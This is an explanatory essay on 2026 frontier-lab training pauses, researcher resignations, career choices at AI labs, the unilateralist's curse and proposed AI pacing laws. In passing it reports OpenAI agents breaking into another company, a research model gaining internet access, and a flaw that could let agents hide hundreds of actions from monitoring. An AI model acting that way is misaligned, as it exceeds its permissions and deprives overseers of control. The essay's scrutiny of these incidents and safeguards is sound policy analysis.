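| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's safeguards, not the pause |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | A Wall Street Journal report |
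| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model, until at least January | Protection against theft, and alignment | None on the dates, though a share prospectus also mentions a delay |

Both companies also moved staff. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

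OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model, is probably its most convincing sacrifice. It gave up a product it could have sold, shortly before its annual developer conference. Exame, citing the Journal, says the shelved model did worse in safety tests than its predecessor. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since another break-in by one of its agents would have been very expensive.

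The late-September pause was less disruptive, because it lasted only about a week. OpenAI used it to let teams of agents attack its defences, and says it repaired the flaws they found. In October METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI models, described other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but that they had not checked this.

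Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards group, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

His complaint applies equally to Anthropic's delay in November. Anthropic had planned to start training its next model that month but postponed this by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued, but Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

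The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. The post accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. It notes that Anthropic's products still appeared on schedule, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

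Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. But he puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months, and six weeks is less than a quarter of that. A company worried mainly about China could therefore accept a longer delay than one worried about OpenAI.

A six-week delay also looks small beside the speed of recent progress. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that METR has estimated Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing at about twice last year's rate. Even if the company stopped completely for six weeks and then continued at that rate, it would make about 92 weeks of progress in a year, measured at last year's speed ((52 − 6) × 2). The delay gives researchers a little more time to work on safeguards, but it offsets only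 a small part of the acceleration.

### Has restraint spread?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By late November OpenAI was proposing limits of its own. The July break-in had given it a strong reason to change its mind even without Anthropic's example, so the change may not be evidence of a race to the top.

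The promise of *embedded evaluators* is a clearer case of copying. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team, such as one from METR, the kind of continuing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Within days, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun to work with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

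On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can monitor them better, and Altman endorsed the proposal. Pachocki would measure that level partly by *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it had fallen to about 0.76 when a model began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

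Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total prediction error of 9.1. If one company divides the passage into ten tokens, its model's error averages 0.91 per token, while a company that divides it into 13 gets 0.70, and its model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so the measure would make its models look closer to any limit. Measuring the error per character would solve this problem, but companies would still have to agree on the test data.

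OpenAI published its own measurements as a first step, accepting the small but real disadvantage of showing competitors where it stood. No other developer appears to have agreed to the limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In October, Altman had taken his staff through three proposals for slowing the industry, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that companies would find it hard to agree on any of them.

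Google, meanwhile, released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the website Freedom Bunker, which is not a very reliable source. If the count is right, restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic had not visibly slowed their largest rival by then, though a few weeks is too short a time to expect much effect.

### Did these companies speed up the race?

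ChatGPT changed the behaviour of OpenAI's competitors more clearly than any other release. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had not given the public unrestricted access to it. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". Microsoft invested again in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly putting in $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. That spring, Hinton told the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, but that competition had since changed this.

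Anthropic may have hastened the release of ChatGPT, even though it was holding Claude back. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders hurried the release partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Their account relies on the recollections of OpenAI employees. If they are right, Anthropic's work on Claude helped start the commercial race that the company was trying not to start. Anthropic could hardly have prevented this except by not building Claude.

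Safety research also helped make ChatGPT a success. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that they could train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They developed the method to make AI safer, and it later turned language models that merely continued a text into assistants that followed instructions. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well commercially, so the method had not sped up the industry much. He is well placed to judge, but he also has an obvious motive to reach that conclusion.

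How much ChatGPT accelerated AI depends on when another company would have had a similar success. Meta released two chatbots in 2022, and neither caught on. Google and Anthropic both had better ones that they had not released. A popular chatbot would probably have appeared within a year or two, which suggests that OpenAI brought the investment boom forward by months rather than decades. This is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

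Rivals have also followed Anthropic's products. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in February 2025. OpenAI released a comparable tool in April and Google in June. Both companies were already working on coding agents, so the dates do not prove that Anthropic hurried them. They do seem to have followed Claude Code a little faster than Anthropic's safety policy, which took OpenAI three months to respond to and Google DeepMind eight.

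According to Exame, Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to AI automating the work. If he is right, this year's speed partly reflects decisions OpenAI made years ago. Competition with Anthropic and Google may have influenced those decisions, but so did the prospect of enormous profits, which would have attracted money to AI anyway.

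Anthropic's effect is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what its founders would have done instead. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI's reputation in 2020. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have been more careful, but it might also have developed its models faster.

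## Should a worried researcher join, stay or leave?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

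Coxon expected people to ask why anyone who feared a catastrophe would keep building the technology, and he answered separately for each company. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the danger but feel "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. The Anthropic answer is the careful-leader argument from an employee's point of view. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports a similar explanation from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and, speaking for himself, said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither explanation mentions curiosity, which counts slightly against the motive claim, though people may prefer to give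 more serious reasons in public.

Coxon thought the reasoning at Anthropic was arrogant. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translated his posts into Turkish, he argued that nobody should start such a gamble from a private company's internal chat. He thought anyone who responds to the race by trying to speed up alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists, and he did not have that confidence. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible, though preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models.

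Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes posts in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger stayed at Anthropic because he found the case for racing good enough, but he does not give his reason in the posts she quotes.

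Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, so they probably disagree about where a researcher can reduce it. Suppose the risk is 20% if the companies keep racing and 5% if governments make them slow down, and that a slowdown is currently unlikely. A safety researcher who cuts the 20% by a hundredth of a percentage point then does about as much good as a campaigner who raises the chance of a slowdown by a fifteenth of a point (0.01 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.067). Nobody can measure effects that small. Coxon had trained models and Hubinger had spent years on safety, so quite possibly each chose correctly.

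### What can a worried person do from inside?

The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the best-known advice on this question, which is that the answer is complicated. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) drew on three surveys of people the charity considers experts. The last substantial revision was in August 2024, before the break-ins of 2026 and before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The charity also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

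Access is the most solid advantage of working inside a frontier lab. Safety researchers there can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they can talk to the people who built the systems. They can also find out whether the engineers will follow the safety procedures they design.

Influence over the company is less certain. 80,000 Hours thinks it shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, and advises staff who want it to spend nearly all their time doing their own work well, because managers listen more to high performers. Staff have sometimes succeeded in influencing their company. 80,000 Hours' newer page, *What should you do next?*, urges lab staff to use their influence while they still have it. It reports that employees' complaints about OpenAI's political activities led the company to make "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but doesn't say what the commitments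 were.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company's overall effect need not settle whether to work there, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also concedes that his project may not address the main danger, since better instructions will not prevent a catastrophe caused by models that disobey them.

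An insider might also learn of a danger before the public does and raise the alarm, but a company is likely to restrict its most worrying results to senior staff. An employee who goes public can usually do so only once, because the company will keep them away from sensitive work afterwards. There may never be one discovery that outsiders would recognise as proof, so someone who waits for unmistakable evidence may wait too long.

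The last argument for joining is that a careful person keeps out a careless one, as George the chemist could have done. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the broader claim that harmful work does no extra harm if somebody else would have done it. Companies try to hire the best applicant, so an offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is dangerous. The same reasoning makes a good safety researcher more valuable, because the runner-up would probably have found less.

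### Why do some people refuse altogether?

Other people who fear a catastrophe say that nobody should work at a frontier lab, even on safety. They argue that the labs mainly produce more capable AI and that none has a workable plan for controlling a superintelligence, as Hubinger admits of his own lab. They think one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that the company will use whatever that researcher discovers to improve its next product. Their standard example is training on people's judgements, the safety method that helped make ChatGPT a success.

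Safety staff also lend a company their reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that people who care about safety should tell the public they do not condone work at these labs. Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic sends a signal. He published his disagreements with the company partly so that readers would not take his job as an endorsement of everything it does. But far more people will hear that someone well known for worrying about AI joined the company than will read his reservations.

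A lab with fewer safety researchers might carry on at the same speed with worse safeguards, though advocates of total refusal assume it would slow down. If Marks is right that commercial pressure and competition set the pace, the safety team's departure would not weaken either. The advocates' stronger argument is that talented people have good alternatives. Government institutes and non-profits such as METR now do serious safety research, and 80,000 Hours recommends them too.

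Both camps worry about what the job does to a person's judgement. Pay at these companies is very high, and shares that vest over time reward people for staying. Because of this, 80,000 Hours reports, some employees leave later than they think they should. Most colleagues who praise the company's approach will be sincere, but people who distrusted it mostly never applied or have already left. Carlsmith meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see Anthropic's shares lose value. But he would not promise never to move towards his colleagues' views, since those might turn out to be right. This is reasonable, but if his mind does change, he cannot easily tell whether the arguments or the surroundings changed it.

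Coxon's case shows that money matters even to people who can resist it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

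Junior staff have little power over any of this. Coxon told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but he decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race" (Mint, *Who is Jacob Coxon?*).

### Does it matter what the job is?

The arguments above apply very differently to different jobs. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid most roles at frontier labs unless they trust the company so much that they would be delighted to see it succeed. It makes exceptions for work aimed directly at catastrophic risks. The judgements in the table are mostly informed guesses.

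| Work | Effect on the speed of AI progress | Effect on safety | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Probably the largest | Little directly | Avoid, unless you fully trust the company |
| Fine-tuning and applications | Smaller, partly by attracting investment | Little directly | Avoid, with the same exception |
| Sales, fundraising and communications | Indirect, through the company's success | Little directly | Avoid, with the same exception |
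| Alignment research | Some, since obedient models are more useful | Probably outweighs the added speed, though experts disagree | Often worth doing |
| Protecting models from theft | Probably little | Keeps powerful systems from thieves | Probably good at any company |

Pretraining is in the first row, so Coxon left the kind of job that both camps advise against. Hubinger stayed in a kind that 80,000 Hours often recommends, so both choices are consistent with the charity's advice. The camps disagree about the safety job that Coxon considered and turned down.

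One argument for speeding up even the work in the first row is too weak by itself to justify taking a capabilities job. The argument is that if AI research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could have much more computing power behind it and spread too fast for anyone to respond. But AI companies pay for much of the growth in chips because they expect better models, so slower progress would probably slow that growth too. 80,000 Hours treats the argument as one consideration among several.

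The case for joining is stronger for safety work, particularly security and tests that could show a model is dangerous. This work is useful even if the company's leaders are less careful than they claim. Research that mainly makes a model pleasant and obedient is harder to defend, because the company would pay for it anyway. A job can also change after someone accepts it, and the charity has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for other roles instead.

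### What do resignations achieve?

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, made much the same complaint when he resigned in May 2024 and got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team resigned in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million views in its first two days. Even that much attention surprised Sharma, who wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly.

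Lichtenberg (2026) gives these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and attributes the difference to timing. Leike was more senior than Coxon and his argument was no weaker. But by September 2026 many Americans had turned against the AI industry over its data centres, and in one poll 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also describes an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true or false warnings, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right. Gizmodo noted that he had revealed no secrets, and he agreed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

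Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The speaker of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safety bills, asked Coxon to testify in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Speeches and hearings are still a long way from a law, and the July break-in had already alarmed many of the same people. Investors were not put off, and Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. In an AFP interview that The Standard republished, Coxon, who by then planned to work for a non-profit, said that only political action would slow the companies down.

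The resignation also prompted three safety researchers at Anthropic, Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, to publicly confirm much of what Coxon had said. Their statements are better evidence than his, because they knew the company's safety work much better than he did after four months there, and they had more to lose. Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely, but these three spoke openly without leaving. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the company agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there.

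Staff have had their largest effects by acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs (Nolan gives more than 1,300) signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. With a joint letter, as with the flu researchers' joint pause, nobody has to fear acting alone. The most successful collective threat so far came in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board dismissed Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Within days he was back in charge and most of the board had gone. The threat had nothing to do with caution, but it shows that a company can't ignore several hundred resignations the way it can ignore one, provided the staff agree on what they want.

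### Do resignations leave a company less careful?

The economist Albert Hirschman described a general form of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

Suppose one in five researchers at a company would object to an unsafe release, and the company picks five at random to review each release. The chance that at least one of the five objects to an unsafe release is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If half of the objectors resign and are replaced by people who would not object, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This drop matters only if managers sometimes listen to objections.

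OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest real case. Several senior members of Leike's team left, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The departures may have ended OpenAI's main group working on superintelligence, or the company may have already stopped supporting the group, which made staying pointless. Both could be partly true. The researchers stayed in the field. Fortune (2024) found that Anthropic benefited most, and Leike himself moved there, so some caution shifted from one company to another.

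The departures of 2024 led to the end of at least one practice at OpenAI, which had been using financial pressure to make staff who left sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, did not sign, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. The practice became public that May, and OpenAI dropped it after an outcry. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could escape human control.

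Later events do not show whether OpenAI became less careful. In 2026 it paused training and shelved a model, which would have been less likely if it had no cautious people left, but it acted after its agents had broken into another company. Marks said that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, worried people remain at the top despite the resignations, though they are still building the technology. This evidence is all anecdotal. A proper test would compare similar teams that did and did not lose their most cautious members, and companies would have to release private records.

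A researcher therefore has little reason to stay just to keep the average level of caution up. The choice should depend more on whether anyone acts on their objections. Researchers who have changed decisions should be slow to leave, but those whose warnings are ignored give up little influence by resigning. They can at least explain why in public, unlike Rotblat, who had to hide his reasons when he left Los Alamos.

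### What could a researcher decide in advance?

Researchers should decide what would make them leave before they start, because the job may change their judgement. Carlsmith did some of this publicly, writing that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted. This is a good condition because he and his readers can both tell whether he is still publishing. But although it protects his independence, it doesn't cover the company's conduct.

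Conditions about the company work best if they name events. "I will leave if Anthropic stops taking safety seriously" is nearly useless, because an employee can always find some sign of seriousness. An employee who had written "I will leave if the company withdraws its commitment to pause" in 2023 would have had to either leave in February 2026 or explain to themselves why Anthropic's reasons for the change were good. Without the note, they might have adjusted to the change without noticing.

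A safety researcher could also set conditions about the job itself, such as leaving if managers move them to work that mainly makes models more capable, or if after a year they cannot name one decision that their work changed. Before starting, they could write down how likely they think a catastrophe is, and why. If their estimate has halved two years later, they should be able to point to the experiment or argument that changed their mind, and a friend outside the industry should find it convincing too.

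These conditions only help someone who is able to act on them. 80,000 Hours advises lab staff to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to regularly ask themselves whether they could still switch jobs. A researcher might also decide not to delay any decision about leaving until a vesting date. They should also give the list to somebody outside AI who will ask about it every year, since they could easily revise a promise that nobody else checks, just as a company can revise its safety policy.

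## Who should decide whether dangerous research goes ahead?

A researcher who resigns decides only for himself. If other groups can do the same work, it goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it should, so the most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

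### How does the curse work?

Suppose ten groups could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world and study the project carefully, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that one group gets it right is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is therefore

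1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Although each group is right nine times out of ten, the project will probably happen. The table shows how that chance grows with the number of groups.

| Groups able to act | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

These figures assume that the groups' mistakes are unrelated. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would stay at 10%. Scientists in the same field read the same papers, so the real risk is usually in between.

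In the paper's model, each group estimates the project's value with a random error, as likely to be too low as too high, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so rises to about half with four groups and 82% with ten. The average of ten estimates would probably be close to the true value, but the project goes ahead if even the highest estimate is above zero. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the same effect at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

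Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have released them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who reportedly said in 1859 that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How could well-meaning people avoid it?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this.

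The simplest approach is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as the mirror-life researchers did. But people may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, and sometimes sharing the information is dangerous. When Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, he at first told nobody, so he could not consult the other physicists who were presumably keeping the same secret.

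A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. It should ask what it would mean if every other group had looked at the project and decided against it, since its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. The paper calculates how cautious groups should be when good and bad projects are equally common and a typical error is as large as a typical project's value. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. In the earlier example, where the true value was −1, this rule cuts the chance that at least one of four groups will act from about 50% to 9%. If the true value were +1, at least one of the four would still go ahead 94% of the time.

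*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only groups that fail to allow for it, though people often think it affects all groups. That is correct, but few scientists could do the necessary calculation for a real experiment, and one who badly wants to proceed can easily persuade himself that the others would agree.

The last remedy is to accept someone else's decision while still disagreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the most optimistic person would no longer always get his way. They prefer existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. If ten groups voted and a project needed six votes, the chance of wrongly approving the harmful project would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000, provided the groups' errors were independent and the losers obeyed. Where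 a vote is impossible, each group can try to imagine how one would turn out.

### Would deference also block good research?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

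Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember the dissenters who were right and forget the others. They also argue that scholars used to defer far too much to authority, so the curse may have helped by offsetting this. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so there is less excessive deference to offset. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their concession as an admission that history does not support the principle, but they conceded only that the record is unclear, and nobody seems to have counted the cases.

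The objection is much stronger for leaks and unpopular ideas than for pathogens, because people may be unable to contain a released virus the way they can refute a mistaken idea.

Giving every group a veto would create the opposite bias. If ten groups could each block a beneficial project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one would block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. People who design a rule have to choose which mistake to risk, and they should accept blocking some good projects when the research might cause an irreversible catastrophe and has safer substitutes.

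### Who is best placed to decide?

Ideally, whoever decides would understand the research, gain nothing from it and be able to stop anyone who went ahead anyway. None of the candidates meets all three conditions.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflicts of interest | Power over defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Most about the experiment, often little about its effects | Curiosity, career, money | None |
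| The profession | Broad, if it consults other disciplines | Wants its field to prosper | Can refuse publication, funding or respect |
| Companies acting together | Most about the newest technology | Profit, and keeping out new rivals | Little over companies that do not join |
| A national regulator | Depends on its staff and access | Lobbying, politics, fear of blame | Fines, closure and prison, within its borders |
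| States by treaty | Mostly second-hand | Military and economic advantage | Inspections and sanctions, which are weak against great powers |

Those lower in the table mostly have more power but less first-hand knowledge. This is a reason for researchers and companies to supply the evidence and for somebody else to make the decision. Scientists can sometimes pause research briefly by themselves, as they did before Asilomar, when few groups were involved and nobody had much money at stake. But they can't send anyone to prison, as a court did with He Jiankui.

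Bostrom and colleagues note that if each country follows only its own rules, the unilateralist's curse arises between countries, and the research happens in whichever country judges it most favorably. A treaty can solve this, but if it takes effect only when every country ratifies it, a single mistaken government can block it. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that countries making a shared decision might fairly exclude a government that wants a vote but intends to ignore the result if it loses. Excluding the United States or China would hardly help with AI, because they are the countries that matter most.

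### What have AI researchers asked for?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. None of the leading laboratories paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company four months later. Each company had a reason to wait for the others to pause first, and the letter provided no assurance that they would.

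Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models with an extra year or two. This is a reasonable objection to a six-month research pause, but governments could also have used the time to start on legislation, and would have been three years further along by 2026. In the same essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies must set voluntary standards because "passing laws can take time".

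In October 2025, the Institute issued a new statement that instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter, signed this one. Under the proposal, scientists and the public would decide instead of the companies, but the statement did not specify who would judge when either group had agreed.

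The July 2026 letter from frontier-lab employees, "Pacing the Frontier", appealed to the American government instead. The signatories knew the technology firsthand and would have to slow down themselves. They also had a conflict of interest, since an agreement would let their companies slow down without falling behind each other. But if the race is dangerous, the public would want the same thing, so the conflict doesn't make the request wrong.

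### What does Amodei propose?

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September and proposed three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He noted that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Companies therefore need the government's help even to agree on voluntary limits.

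On 30 November Amodei added five principles for legislation. The table is based on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require of frontier companies |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Accept tests by the government or by testers it has approved, with officials able to block training, internal use or release |
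| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees |
| Speed limit | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, or longer if the regulator says so |
| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that match a model's capabilities, or have officials block its training or deployment |

The speed limit addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The wait would give people time to examine each model before it helped build the next. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training certain new models before using them to improve their successors.

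A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six, but neither would limit how much AI improved in each round. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The regulator could address his concern by extending the wait, if officials were willing to use that power against companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

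Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that approving models one at a time would work. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for testing and standards, but it doesn't show that a ban is the only alternative. A law could put the burden of proof on the company, so that it had to wait whenever the tests were inconclusive. That might stop development for years, which Amodei says he does not want.

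Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, liked the essay but did not believe that Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had supported just one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let officials block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak of a bill that month put Anthropic on the defensive. The October draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position in June, when, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for an agency that could block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

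Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, so Bullock goes too far in claiming that everything in its lobbying fits a wish to avoid oversight. But those laws mostly require companies to publish information, and do not let officials stop them. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it, which would provide better evidence than another essay.

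### Should companies set the pace at all?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks they should not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. If the company's own funders paid them well, they would depend on people with money in the company. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did, many would soon apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting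 firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

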